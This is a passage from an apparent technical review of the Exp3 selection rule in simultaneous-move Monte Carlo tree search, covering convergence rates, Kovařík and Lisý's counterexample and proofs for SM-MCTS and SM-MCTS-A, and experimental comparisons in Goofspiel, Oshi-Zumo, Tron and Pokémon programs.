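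Player 2's equilibrium strategy is half left and half right in both games, but player 1's depends on the sign of ε. If player 2 plays the equilibrium, top and bottom both lose ½ on average, so player 1 learns nothing about the sign. If player 2 plays left with probability ½ + δ, the average loss from top is ½ + δ/3 − 2δε. The effect of ε on this loss is proportional to δε, so player 1 needs about 1/(δε)² rounds to detect it.

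If only the average strategy needs a small error, player 2 can keep δ large, and T rounds are enough to detect an ε of about T^(−1/2). If every current strategy must have an error of at most e, δ can be no larger than about e. Player 1 can then miss an ε of about size e unless T · e⁴ is at least of order 1, so e cannot fall faster than T^(−1/4).

If the error needs to be small only on average over runs, the players can do better by deviating a lot in a few rounds. Suppose they explore freely with probability e and otherwise play their best estimate. They then need T · e · e² to be of order 1, which gives e of order T^(−1/3). Fiegel and colleagues achieve this rate with a procedure in which both players either run a round of Exp3-IX or play its average strategies so far. The players need a shared random number to explore at the same time, which a program that controls both can provide.

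The stronger guarantee also makes learning slower. With an exploration probability of t^(−1/3), only about 15,000 of the first million rounds update Exp3-IX. In the other 985,000, the players use what they have already learned.

In the table, the last column gives the number of rounds needed for an error of 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Method | What must converge | Rate | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
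| Tuned Exp3 | Average | T^(−1/2) | 10⁴ |
| Exp3-IX with shared exploration | Current, on average over runs | t^(−1/3) | 10⁶ |
| Log-barrier penalty | Current, with high probability | t^(−1/4) | 10⁸ |
| Playing the running average | Current, with high probability | t^(−1/5) | 10¹⁰ |
| Entropy term | Current, with high probability | t^(−1/8) | 10¹⁶ |

Exp3 ran at 54,000 iterations a second in five-card Goofspiel. At that speed, 10⁴ rounds take about a fifth of a second and 10⁸ take about half an hour. Making the current strategy converge can also weaken a player's protection against other opponents. The entropy method of Cai and colleagues guarantees an average regret of order t^(−1/8) against an adversary, a weaker bound than the T^(−1/2) of tuned Exp3.

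Most of the slowdown disappears if the players see each other's actions. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm whose current strategy converges at a rate of t^(−1/2) with high probability. The algorithm estimates the whole payoff matrix, solves it with a log-barrier penalty and plays each solution for twice as many rounds as the previous one, so a million rounds need only about 20 updates. The penalty has to keep poor actions in play because the players can learn how exploitable a pair of actions is only by trying other pairs, some of which may be much worse. Mixing uniform exploration into the estimated equilibrium instead gives only t^(−1/4).

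A search program knows both players' actions, so it could use this method at a node with fixed payoffs. But it would have to store a matrix instead of one total per action, and it would gain little. As Cai and colleagues point out, a player who needs a good strategy only at the end can run any low-regret algorithm and output the average. Convergence of the current strategy matters when the result of each round matters, or when averaging is difficult, as it is for strategies stored in neural networks. In a search, the rounds are only simulated, so their results don't matter, and the average requires just one extra running sum per action. A program that uses Exp3's last probabilities avoids storing that sum but loses the equilibrium guarantee, however long it runs.

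## Why the guarantee does not carry over to whole game trees

In a matrix game, each pair of actions has a fixed payoff. Higher up in a game tree, a pair of actions leads to another position where two copies of the selection rule are still learning, and the payoff depends on how they play.

The first convergence proof for simultaneous-move search, from 2013, covers only searches that pass average results up the tree. Passing up the latest result, as most programs do, worked just as well in the experiments. But Lisý and colleagues told a reviewer that the proof does not apply to this method, because positions above the bottom level no longer behave like matrix games with small errors. Kovařík and Lisý later showed that no proof could cover every low-regret rule, because both players can have no regret at any position while the search as a whole settles far from equilibrium.

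### Results that wait

In a matrix game, an unchosen row i would have earned a(i, j) against column j, but in a tree it would have earned whatever value the search would have returned from the position that i and j lead to.

That position changes only when the search visits it. If its next visit would return 0, then until the search makes that visit, the pair (i, j) is worth 0 every time player 2 chooses j, even if the position returns 1 on half of its visits. Kovařík and Lisý note that a program could compute the next result of every child position in advance and store it until needed. The program would run much more slowly, but the search would behave the same way.

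A stored result counts once in the player's total reward but may count many times in the regret calculation. If an action's bad results stay stored longer than its good ones, the action looks worse than it is.

### No regret anywhere, and half the value lost

Kovařík and Lisý build their counterexample from a game with two positions. At the root, player 1 chooses X or Y, and player 2 has no choice. X ends the game with payoff 0. Y leads to Matching Pennies, where player 1 chooses U or D and player 2 chooses L or R. Player 1 gets 1 for (U, L) or (D, R) and 0 otherwise. Matching Pennies is worth ½, so player 1 should always choose Y, and the whole game is worth ½.

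Suppose player 1 repeats Y, X, X, Y at the root. On successive visits to Matching Pennies, the players go through (U, L), (U, R), (D, R), (D, L) and start again. Eight iterations complete both patterns:

| Iteration | Root | Matching Pennies | Payoff | What Y would have paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | (U, L) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | X | not visited | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | X | not visited | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Y | (U, R) | 0 | 0 |
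| 5 | Y | (D, R) | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | X | not visited | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | X | not visited | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Y | (D, L) | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs repeat the sequence 1, 0, 0, 0, so player 1 averages ¼. The last column also averages ¼. In iterations 2 and 3, the next result from Matching Pennies is the 0 that player 1 receives in iteration 4. Y therefore seems to have a payoff of 0 in iterations 2, 3 and 4, and player 1 has no regret at the root for choosing X half the time.

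There is no regret in Matching Pennies either. Over the four visits, player 1 wins twice. Always playing U against L, R, R, L would also have won twice, as would always playing D. Player 2 wins the other two visits and could not have done better by always playing the same action.

But if player 1 had chosen Y every time, the results from Matching Pennies would have been 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, for an average of ½. The action frequencies are half X and half Y at the root, and half for each action for both players in Matching Pennies. Player 1 can gain ¼ by always choosing Y at the root.

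### A Hannan consistent rule that follows the pattern

A player who repeats a fixed pattern is not Hannan consistent, because an opponent could learn the pattern and exploit it. Kovařík and Lisý therefore use a rule that, for a chosen ε, alternates between safe phases, in which it runs an ordinary ε-Hannan consistent algorithm, and pattern phases. During a pattern phase, it plays the opposite of the prescribed action with probability ε and uses the payoff to check whether the opponent is still following the pattern. If the estimated share of deviations is about to exceed 2ε, the rule starts a longer safe phase.

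At the root, the rule instead checks that X gives a payoff of 0 and that Y's payoffs alternate between 1 and 0. Each check lasts two iterations so that the payoffs stay synchronized with the root's choices.

When these rules play each other, with probability 1 they eventually enter a pattern phase and never leave it, and the checks add only a small multiple of ε to their regret. Against any other opponent, either deviations are rare and the regret stays small, or the rule keeps returning to safe phases. As with Exp3, running the rule in longer and longer phases with a shrinking ε makes it fully Hannan consistent. A single algorithm can play all the parts if duplicate actions are added to the game so that the number of available actions identifies the position and player.

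By Theorem 4.1, there is a simultaneous-move zero-sum game and a Hannan consistent rule for which the average strategy in SM-MCTS almost surely converges outside the set of ⅕-Nash equilibria. The limit is a ¼-equilibrium, since player 1 can gain exactly ¼ by deviating. The rule keeps trying every joint action, so the failure does not come from neglecting part of the tree.

The theorem is about this specially built rule, not Exp3, which finds the right move in the same game. X always yields 0, so its total stays at 0. The total for Y rises whenever player 1 wins at Matching Pennies, and if γ is below ½, Exp3's regret guarantee ensures that player 1 keeps winning there. The total for Y therefore grows without limit, and Exp3 ends up choosing Y with probability 1 − γ/2. Exp3 may still fail in other games.

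Kovařík and Lisý conjecture that plain SM-MCTS converges if its selection rules are Hannan consistent and their strategies change slowly enough, because slow changes make it hard for the root to stay synchronized with the payoffs below. They give Exp3 as an example of such a rule. Exp3 fits that description better with a shrinking learning rate than with a constant γ, because with a constant γ its log-odds keep moving by at least η with every win in Matching Pennies.

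### Why counterfactual regret minimisation is immune

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) also runs a separate learner at every position but measures regret differently. It values an action by the payoff the player would get by steering towards that position, taking the action and then following the current strategy. It multiplies this payoff by the probability that the opponent's moves and any chance events allow the game to reach the position, leaving out the player's own probability of going there.

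With this definition, a player's average regret in the whole game is at most the sum of the positive average regrets at the individual positions. Kovařík and Lisý credit this theorem to a 2007 paper by Martin Zinkevich and colleagues. They use the counterexample to show that no such inequality holds for the regrets in SM-MCTS, since the regrets at its positions add up to 0 but the regret in the whole game is ¼.

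CFR would detect the missing quarter as regret in Matching Pennies, because it evaluates the strategies there in every iteration, including those in which player 1 chooses X. Over the eight iterations in the table, the actions in place there are (U, L) once, (U, R) three times, (D, R) once and (D, L) three times. Player 1's actions would win in only two of the eight. Player 2's action is L in four of them, so always playing U would win four times. The regret is therefore 2 in total, or ¼ per iteration, and a low-regret learner would have to abandon the pattern.

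Basic CFR needs a pass through the whole tree in every iteration, which online outcome sampling avoids at the price of much noisier results.

### Passing up the average

SM-MCTS-A removes the effect of waiting in another way. Each node stores its number of visits and the total payoff from them. After an iteration, the search passes up each node's latest payoff and its average payoff so far. It uses the average to update the parent's selection rules and adds the latest payoff to the parent's total.

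In the counterexample, the averages from successive visits to Matching Pennies are 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗ and so on, approaching ½. Because the averages are soon close to ½, Y appears to be worth about ½ in almost every iteration, however long the delay before each average is used. Any Hannan consistent rule at the root must therefore choose Y nearly all the time.

Kovařík and Lisý prove in Theorem 5.4 that if both players use an ε-Hannan consistent rule with guaranteed exploration, the action frequencies in SM-MCTS-A almost surely get arbitrarily close to a subgame-perfect 2D(D + 1)ε-equilibrium, where D is the largest number of stages in the game.

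The proof works upwards from the last stage. Each position there is a matrix game, so its average payoff ends up within ε of the game's value. One stage higher, the players face a matrix whose entries are wrong by at most ε.

If the entries at a position are eventually wrong by at most cε, player 1's best row in hindsight appears to earn at least v − cε, because it earns at least the value v with the true entries. Player 1's regret is at most ε, so player 1 averages at least v − (c + 1)ε. The same argument for player 2 gives an upper limit of v + (c + 1)ε. The error in the average payoff therefore grows by at most ε per stage and is at most dε at a position with d stages left.

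The strategies at that position can be somewhat worse. With the true entries, the best row against player 2's frequencies earns at most (c + 1)ε = dε more than player 1's average payoff, which is itself at most dε above the value. Player 2's strategy at that position is therefore exploitable by at most 2dε. An opponent can exploit mistakes at every stage, for a total of

2ε + 4ε + … + 2Dε = D(D + 1)ε.

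Allowing this much for each player gives 2D(D + 1)ε.

The 2013 theorem has the smaller constant 2D² because Lisý and colleagues add the gains only up to 2(D − 1)ε at the root, although their induction gives 2Dε there. The later paper corrects the sum. It also changes the algorithm. In the 2013 version, each node averaged the averages it received, so a value from deep in the tree was averaged several times before it reached the root. SM-MCTS-A averages the actual payoffs at every level and converges faster in practice.

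For ε = 0, the theorem gives convergence to the set of exact equilibria at any depth. Exp3 can meet this condition if each node runs it in the phases described earlier. From one phase to the next, γ halves and the phase length quadruples, so γ² times the phase length stays constant. The expected number of trials of each joint action is therefore at least a fixed number in every phase, which guarantees exploration.

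### When the latest result is enough

Plain SM-MCTS needs a further condition on the selection rule. The results from successive visits to the position below a joint action (i, j) can be averaged in two ways. The plain average counts each result once, while the weighted average counts it once for every round in which player 2 chose j while that result was next to be collected, including the round that collected it. A rule has ε-unbiased payoff observations if, in every game and for every joint action at every position, the gap between the two averages is almost surely at most ε in the long run.

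The rules in the counterexample violate this condition. The results from Matching Pennies alternate between 1, with weight 1, and 0, with weight 3. Their plain average is ½, but their weighted average is (1·1 + 3·0)/(1 + 3) = ¼.

Players who draw their actions from fixed probabilities satisfy the condition, because how long a result waits is unrelated to its size. With Exp3, both the waits and the results depend on what has happened so far. Constant exploration makes very long waits rare. The chance that a result is still waiting after player 2 has chosen j another k times is at most (1 − γ/K)ᵏ, where K is player 1's number of actions. But even short waits can cause bias if bad results consistently wait longer than good ones.

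If an ε-Hannan consistent rule with guaranteed exploration also has ε-unbiased payoff observations, the average strategy in plain SM-MCTS gets arbitrarily close to a (12(2ᴰ − 1) − 8D)ε-equilibrium (Theorem 5.12).

The proof is similar to the one for SM-MCTS-A, but the errors grow faster. The payoffs a player collects depend on the plain averages, while the regret for other actions depends on the weighted ones. If the plain averages are within cε of the true values, the weighted averages are within (c + 1)ε. The regret measured with the true values is then at most

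ε + cε + (c + 1)ε = 2(c + 1)ε.

This becomes the error in the average payoff at the next stage up. From the last stage upward, the errors are ε, 4ε, 10ε, 22ε and so on, more than doubling each time. In SM-MCTS-A they are ε, 2ε, 3ε and 4ε.

### What the bounds are worth

For three stages, the constant is 2 · 3 · 4 = 24 with SM-MCTS-A and 12 · 7 − 24 = 60 with plain SM-MCTS. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so no player can ever gain more than 1 by deviating, and a bound of 1 or more is vacuous. For Exp3 with constant exploration, ε is γ. The table shows how small γ must be for each theorem to say anything, assuming for plain SM-MCTS that Exp3 also has γ-unbiased payoff observations:

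| Stages | Constant, SM-MCTS-A | γ must be below | Constant, plain SM-MCTS | γ must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.083 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.042 | 60 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.017 | 332 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 220 | 0.0045 | 12,196 | 0.00008 |

The tuned game programs used values of γ between 0.1 and 0.8, so both bounds are vacuous for them in any game with two or more stages.

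The constants are somewhat larger than necessary. Adding the two players' regrets at the root, as in the matrix-game proof, halves the root's contribution. The constant for SM-MCTS-A then becomes 2D², which is 18 for three stages, and the constant for plain SM-MCTS falls from 60 to 40. γ would still have to be below 0.056 for SM-MCTS-A and below 0.025 for plain SM-MCTS.

Neither theorem says how long the search must run. A 2015 version of the paper has a finite-time bound for SM-MCTS-A, which the later version omits. For a game with N positions and at most b actions, Kovařík and Lisý show that the frequencies form a 4D(D + 1)ε-equilibrium with high probability after

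16^(D−1) · ε^(−(D−1)) · (b/γ)^(D(D−1)/2) · log(2N − 2) · T_A

iterations, where T_A is the time the selection rule needs to bring its regret below ε reliably. With three stages and three actions per player, there are 91 positions. For ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.01, the bound is about 9 × 10¹³ times T_A, and the error it guarantees is 0.96, barely below the vacuous level. Backward induction solves the same game exactly with 91 small linear programs.

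Kovařík and Lisý call their estimate too pessimistic because, with a suitable γ, their test searches settled within a million iterations. In an earlier reply to reviewers, Lisý and colleagues said they did not expect finite-time bounds to favour the search over backward induction in theory.

### How exploration costs add up with depth

Kovařík and Lisý show that part of the dependence on depth is real, using a one-player game in which Exp3's exploration at later positions makes it choose badly at earlier ones. At each position except the last, the player can continue, stop for a fixed payoff or take a dead end worth 0. At the last position, continuing yields 1 and the dead end yields 0, so a player who always continues gets 1.

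With γ = 0.1 and three positions, the stopping payoffs can be set so that Exp3 goes wrong as follows:

1. At the last position, Exp3 learns to continue but explores the dead end in 5% of visits, so it earns 0.95.
2. At the middle position, stopping pays slightly more than 0.95. Exp3 learns to stop there. It takes the dead end in one visit out of 30 and earns about 0.918.
3. At the first position, stopping pays slightly more than 0.918. Exp3 stops again and earns about 0.888.

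The loss is 0.112. With D stages it is about Dγ/3, because each extra stage adds about γ/3. With ten positions and the same γ, Exp3's payoff is only about 0.70.

Removing the exploration from the final strategy hardly helps. In the ten-position game, the player then always stops at the first position and earns about 0.72. Stopping there is wrong only because the search estimated the value of continuing from later play that included exploration. SM-MCTS-A has the same error because its average results include the same exploration.

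With more dead ends at each position, the loss per stage approaches γ. Kovařík and Lisý also found artificial rules whose error reaches 3Dε, or 2Dε after they removed the exploration, so any bound must grow at least linearly with depth. They suspect that a linear bound holds for both kinds of search but leave the question open.

Measured errors were far below the theoretical limits. In random games with three actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, Kovařík and Lisý ran plain SM-MCTS using Exp3 with γ = 0.2. The final error grew with depth, but with six stages it averaged about 0.25 and never exceeded 0.3. The constant in Theorem 5.12 is 708 for six stages, which would allow an error of 142.

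### Testing Exp3 for bias

Kovařík and Lisý could not prove that Exp3 or regret matching has unbiased payoff observations, so they measured the gap between the plain and weighted averages at the root of four kinds of games: Goofspiel, Oshi-Zumo and Anti with five stages, and random games with three. For each setting, they made 50 runs of up to 100 million iterations and recorded the largest gap for any joint action in any run. The gap eventually approached zero in every game, and did so faster with more exploration.

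Before that, the gap could be large. In Anti, where stopping looks attractive until the search has learned to play the later stages, the gap repeatedly jumped up and then shrank. An action that looks bad is rarely chosen, so its early, poor results are far apart in time and get large weights. Once its results improve, the player chooses it more often, so the good results get small weights.

For example, suppose an action returns 0.2 on its first 1,000 uses, which come 50 rounds apart, and 0.8 on its next 1,000, which come 1.25 rounds apart on average. The plain average of its returns is 0.5, but the average weighted by these gaps is 0.21. After another million uses like the second 1,000, the plain average is 0.80 and the weighted average is 0.78. The bias disappears as long as the values lower in the tree eventually settle, but this takes longer when γ is small.

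A stricter test, on Goofspiel with four cards and γ = 0.001, checked whether the gap would fall below 0.001. It easily did for joint actions that both players chose more often than exploration alone would produce. If one of the two actions came up only through exploration, the gap seemed to be heading below 0.001. If both actions came up only that way, even a billion iterations were too few, because such a pair has a probability of (0.001/4)² per iteration and so comes up only about 60 times, not enough for an average accurate to 0.001. Kovařík and Lisý point out that these pairs matter little, because the convergence proof weights each gap by how often the players choose those actions.

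These tests support using Exp3 in plain SM-MCTS, but they covered only the roots of a few small games, whereas the condition applies to every position in every game.

### The price of the stronger guarantee

The proof for SM-MCTS-A covers Exp3, and the algorithm needs only two extra numbers per node. But in Kovařík and Lisý's experiments, it never ended up closer to equilibrium than plain SM-MCTS, and it usually took longer. The difference was greatest in Anti with Exp3, where SM-MCTS-A could need ten times as many iterations to reach the same error. The pattern was similar in Oshi-Zumo. With regret matching, the two versions were almost equally fast except in Anti.

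The delay occurs because the early mistakes of the players below stay in the average long after their play has improved. In 2013, Lisý and colleagues compared the two approaches on random games using regret matching. Passing up averages was slightly slower in every case, and the difference grew with depth. They also searched systematically through small two-stage games for one where averaging did better and found none.

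Plain SM-MCTS with Exp3 is therefore the better choice in practice but lacks a convergence proof for whole trees. Kovařík and Lisý's 2020 analysis in *Machine Learning* left the unbiased-observation property of Exp3 unproved. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) tests Exp3 in a tree search guided by a neural network, but the convergence result it cites for Exp3 covers only one-stage games. The question still appears to be open.

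## How Exp3 performs against other selection rules

No proof covers Exp3 in plain SM-MCTS, so the evidence for using it in whole trees is experimental. Teytaud and Flory used it in 2011 for Urban Rivals, an online card game in which players briefly hide some of their choices, and Bošanský and colleagues report that it worked well there. In 2012, Perick, St-Pierre, Maes and Ernst compared Exp3 with several upper-confidence rules and other selection rules in Tron. Lanctot, Lisý and Winands later tested Exp3 in Goofspiel, with advice from Teytaud on optimising it. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games with Applications to Goofspiel*, they report that every other method they tried was less exploitable than UCT, but that regret matching and online outcome sampling performed best.

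The broadest comparison is the 2016 study by Bošanský and colleagues. They measured how close each method came to equilibrium in games small enough to compute a best response, then ran matches between the methods on larger versions of the same games. The study is ten years old and none of its programs used a neural network, so its results are better evidence about the selection rules themselves than about today's best programs.

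### Errors in small games

In the small games, each search ran for 500 seconds. The figures below are the two players' total error, averaged over at least 20 runs. Bošanský and colleagues tried at least three exploration settings per method and reported the best, which for Exp3 was almost always γ = 0.1. Where the payoffs are 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the largest possible error is 2. They give final figures for Oshi-Zumo and Tron:

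| Game | Largest possible error | Exp3 | UCT | Regret matching | Online outcome sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tron, 5 × 6 board | 2 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.05 | close to 0 |
| Oshi-Zumo, 10 coins, win or loss | 2 | 1.88 | 1.50 | just over 1 | 0.29 |
| Oshi-Zumo, 10 coins, final position | 8 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 1.41 | 0.45 |

In Tron, Exp3 finished closer to equilibrium than regret matching and far closer than UCT. In Oshi-Zumo with win-or-loss payoffs, its error was 1.88, almost the largest possible. Because the game is symmetric and has value 0, a best-responding opponent would earn 0.94 a game on average, which requires winning nearly every time.

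UCT did better than Exp3 in Oshi-Zumo, and Bošanský and colleagues suggest this is because this version of the game has a pure equilibrium, while Exp3 has to keep exploring. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the small Tron boards also have pure equilibria and UCT did much worse than Exp3 there. The number of actions probably matters more. A Tron player has at most four moves, whereas an Oshi-Zumo player with ten coins starts with ten possible bids. With γ = 0.1, a joint action that neither player favors may come up only once in 10,000 visits if each player has ten actions, compared with once in 1,600 if each has four. All the sampling methods converged slowly in Oshi-Zumo, and Exp3 also ran the fewest iterations.

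The other games fit this explanation reasonably well. In five-card Goofspiel with a known prize order, Exp3's error eventually came close to zero, while UCT's was still above 0.35 when time ran out. When the payoff was the margin in points, exploration kept the errors of Exp3, UCT and regret matching from approaching zero. In four-card Goofspiel with a random prize order, Exp3 again converged more slowly than online outcome sampling and regret matching. UCT improved in that version, mostly because the game has a pure equilibrium.

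Exp3 was even slower in a pursuit game on a 4 × 4 grid, where one side has many more joint moves because it moves two units at once. UCT got no lower than 1.16 in that game. The methods performed most similarly in a randomly generated game with four actions per player and five rounds. That game's equilibrium needs mixed strategies at most positions, and Exp3 overtook UCT in the longer run.

None of these methods is a sensible way to solve games this small, because backward induction with pruning found an exact equilibrium in 0.64 seconds in five-card Goofspiel and 0.73 seconds in Oshi-Zumo.

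### Matches at one second per move

Bošanský and colleagues ran the matches on games far too large to solve: Goofspiel with 13 cards, Oshi-Zumo with 50 coins, Tron on a 13 × 13 board, random games with 15 rounds, and a pursuit game on a 10 × 10 grid. Each program used an exploration setting tuned for the game, had one second per move, and kept the relevant part of its search tree for the next move. Every pairing played at least 1,000 games, and a draw counted as half a win.

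Exp3's opponents included a random player and the backward-induction program from the tuning matches. The table gives the percentage of games Exp3 won against each opponent, with separate rows for matches in which the sampling programs used an evaluation function instead of rollouts. The evader wins most pursuit games, so the figures for that game average Exp3's results as evader and as pursuer.

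| Game | UCT | Regret matching | Online outcome sampling | Backward induction | Random player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, random prize order | 44.4 | 41.1 | 47.5 | 73.8 | 86.1 |
| Goofspiel, known prize order | 42.9 | 46.5 | 48.2 | 70.0 | 85.8 |
| Oshi-Zumo, rollouts | 17.0 | 44.5 | 42.9 | 15.2 | 98.5 |
| Oshi-Zumo, evaluation function | 19.5 | 58.7 | 66.6 | 47.1 | 98.7 |
| Random games | 32.6 | 42.9 | 56.5 | 46.6 | 96.0 |
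| Tron, rollouts | 35.1 | 44.3 | 53.9 | 33.4 | 97.7 |
| Tron, evaluation function | 50.3 | 45.8 | 45.3 | 46.9 | 98.2 |
| Pursuit game | 32.1 | 44.2 | 53.2 | 37.0 | 99.1 |

Exp3 lost to regret matching in every setting except Oshi-Zumo with an evaluation function, and at best tied with UCT. The margins of error are mostly two or three points. Bošanský and colleagues consider Exp3 the weakest sampling method overall.

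Exp3 beat online outcome sampling mostly in long games, where online outcome sampling's whole-path weighting works badly. In Tron, shortening the simulations with an evaluation function was enough for online outcome sampling to beat Exp3.

Exp3 did well against very weak opponents. In Goofspiel it beat the random player by a wider margin than any other program did, and in the pursuit game it caught a randomly moving evader 98.3% of the time, also the best result. Bošanský and colleagues take the Goofspiel result as a sign that Exp3 converges more slowly against sophisticated play.

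In Oshi-Zumo, the evaluation function helped Exp3 more than it helped regret matching or online outcome sampling. Exp3 lost to both without it, but with it won 58.7% of its games against regret matching and 66.6% against online outcome sampling. This is probably because rollouts add randomness to each payoff, which importance weighting then magnifies. UCT still won four out of five games against Exp3.

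### What accounts for the losses

If UCT's main weakness is that it cannot mix properly, Exp3 should do best against it in games that need the most mixing. Bošanský and colleagues counted the positions that need a mixed strategy in small versions of each game, using an equilibrium found by backward induction. The last column gives Exp3's results against UCT in the corresponding large game, with rollouts:

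| Game | Positions that need mixing in the small version | Share | Exp3's wins against UCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random game | 49,116 of 69,905 | 70% | 32.6% |
| Pursuit game | 7,797 of 257,713 | 3% | 32.1% |
| Goofspiel, known prize order | 321 of 18,426 | 1.7% | 42.9% |
| Tron | 462 of 354,218 | 0.13% | 35.1% |
| Oshi-Zumo | 30 of 258,060 | 0.01% | 17.0% |

Oshi-Zumo fits the prediction because most of its positions have a single best bid, and UCT can stop simulating the alternatives once it has found that bid. Bošanský and colleagues give this explanation for UCT's success in Oshi-Zumo, and a similar one for Tron.

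The random games are an exception, as UCT won two thirds of its matches against Exp3 even though these games need far more mixing than any of the others. The time limit may explain this. Exp3 overtook UCT in the small random game only after a long search, and players have one second per move in a match. The tuned value of γ for these games was 0.6, so Exp3 chose uniformly at random three times out of five. Finding a few good moves quickly seems to matter more in such a short search than mixing them in the right proportions.

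A simple count of positions also gives too little weight to the early moves. In Goofspiel, the equilibrium mixes bids in the opening and at 8 of the 25 second-round positions, while all 14,400 last-round positions are trivial because each player has one card left. In the small Oshi-Zumo game, by contrast, the equilibrium opening bid is pure.

Exp3 performs worse with more actions, in matches as in small games. With 50 possible bids and about 2,500 iterations, it tries each opening bid only about 50 times on average. Its formula is slow to compute, but that explains only some of its losses. Exp3 lost to regret matching in Goofspiel, where it was only a fifth slower, and beat it in Oshi-Zumo with an evaluation function, where the formula was just as slow to compute.

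A wide payoff range caused further losses. When the programs played Goofspiel for points, Exp3 lost to regret matching by an average of 5.0 points, to online outcome sampling by 3.3 and to UCT by 1.7.

In Oshi-Zumo, the corresponding payoff is the wrestler's final distance from the centre, which runs from −4 to 4. Exp3 lost to all four serious opponents by an average of about 3.5 or more. It beat the random player by only 1.3, while the other programs beat the random player by at least 3.6. Rescaling makes a one-step win worth only ⅛ more than a draw, compared with ½ more under win-or-loss payoffs. The smaller difference slows learning, but a factor of four seems too small to explain results this poor.

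### Why small-game errors are a poor guide to matches

In Tron with rollouts, the sampling methods ranked in opposite orders on the small and large boards. On the small board, online outcome sampling came closest to equilibrium, followed by Exp3, regret matching and UCT. On the large board, UCT beat the other three, regret matching beat Exp3 and online outcome sampling, and Exp3 beat only online outcome sampling.

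One reason is the amount of search. The final error in a small game shows how a rule performs after it has had time to learn, but a match depends on its first few thousand choices. In 500 seconds of five-card Goofspiel, Exp3 ran about 1,500 iterations for every position in the game. In the 13-card game, it had about 8,000 iterations per move for a tree with more than 10²⁹ endings. On the small Tron board, UCT was ahead of Exp3 and regret matching during the first ten seconds, and they passed it later.

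The error also includes mistakes that a match may never expose. A best-responding opponent steers the game towards positions where the strategy is weak, including ones the search has barely visited. In a match, most opponents do not know where those weaknesses are, and the program searches again after each move, so it can correct a poor plan for a position if the game reaches it.

PokaiTrainer (Yu, 2026) is a program for the official doubles format of competitive Pokémon, in which both players secretly choose moves for two Pokémon each turn. It normally solves each decision with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). Yu replaced CFR with decoupled UCT, gave it ten times as many iterations and kept everything else the same, including the neural network and the tree. The two versions were about equally strong, with UCT winning 51.7% of 2,048 games.

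Yu then tested both versions against an opponent that knew the program's strategy and all the hidden information, and chose its moves to exploit this knowledge. The opponent won 83.6% of its games against the UCT version but only 49.6% against the CFR version, a large difference that ordinary matches did not reveal.

Yu did not test Exp3, but the result is relevant to the earlier matches. None of the opponents in Bošanský and colleagues' tournament studied how the others played, so Exp3 gained nothing in the matches from having a much lower error than UCT in small games of Goofspiel and Tron. The matches are good evidence about which program wins against a fixed set of opponents at one second per move, but much weaker evidence about which would do well against an opponent with time to look for its weaknesses.

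### Selection rules in 2025 and 2026

Recent programs for simultaneous-move games mostly use regret-based methods or decoupled UCT. PokaiTrainer uses a form of CFR at every decision. It won 59% of 150 best-of-three sets against human players on a public ladder and briefly entered the top 500. Foul Play applies an upper-confidence rule to each side separately. It is an older program for one-on-one Pokémon battles and is still a standard point of comparison. According to Yu, PokéChamp looks for the move with the best worst case among those a language model suggests, and other recent Pokémon programs choose moves directly from a trained model.

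Becker and Sunberg use regret matching in Simultaneous AlphaZero, which extends AlphaZero's combination of tree search and neural networks to simultaneous moves. The networks learn to predict the values of positions as well as the regrets and average strategies from earlier searches, so a new search can start from these predictions instead of from zero. Their reason for preferring regret matching to upper confidence bounds applies equally to Exp3 if γ decreases on a suitable schedule.

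Kumar and colleagues describe regret matching and decoupled UCT as the two commonly used rules and test both in pursuit games. They measure the pursuers' average result against the evader path that is worst for them, with 1 as the best possible score. Regret matching scored higher than UCT on a difficult grid (0.46 to 0.40) and on the map from the board game Scotland Yard (0.73 to 0.68), but UCT scored higher on a map of Atlanta (0.94 to 0.87). The evader in this test commits to its path in advance, so it is less able to exploit a predictable pursuer than Yu's informed opponent would be.

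None of these three systems uses Exp3 as a selection rule. One likely reason is that their searches have more information than Exp3 needs. When Kumar and colleagues' program adds a position to the tree, it immediately estimates the value of every pair of moves on its shortlist. PokaiTrainer fills in a payoff matrix in a similar way, using a game engine and a neural network. A program that already has an estimate for every entry does not need importance weighting, which would add noise.

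Exp3's small memory requirement has also become less valuable. A Pokémon player may have hundreds of options in a turn, which would make a full matrix very large. In most positions in the tree, PokaiTrainer uses its neural network to cut these to 16 per player, so the matrix has only 256 entries.

The 2024 study of zero-shot interactions still tested Exp3 in tree search, and the 2026 study of quantum routing uses it in a one-stage game, so the few systems above are not evidence that Exp3 has fallen out of use.
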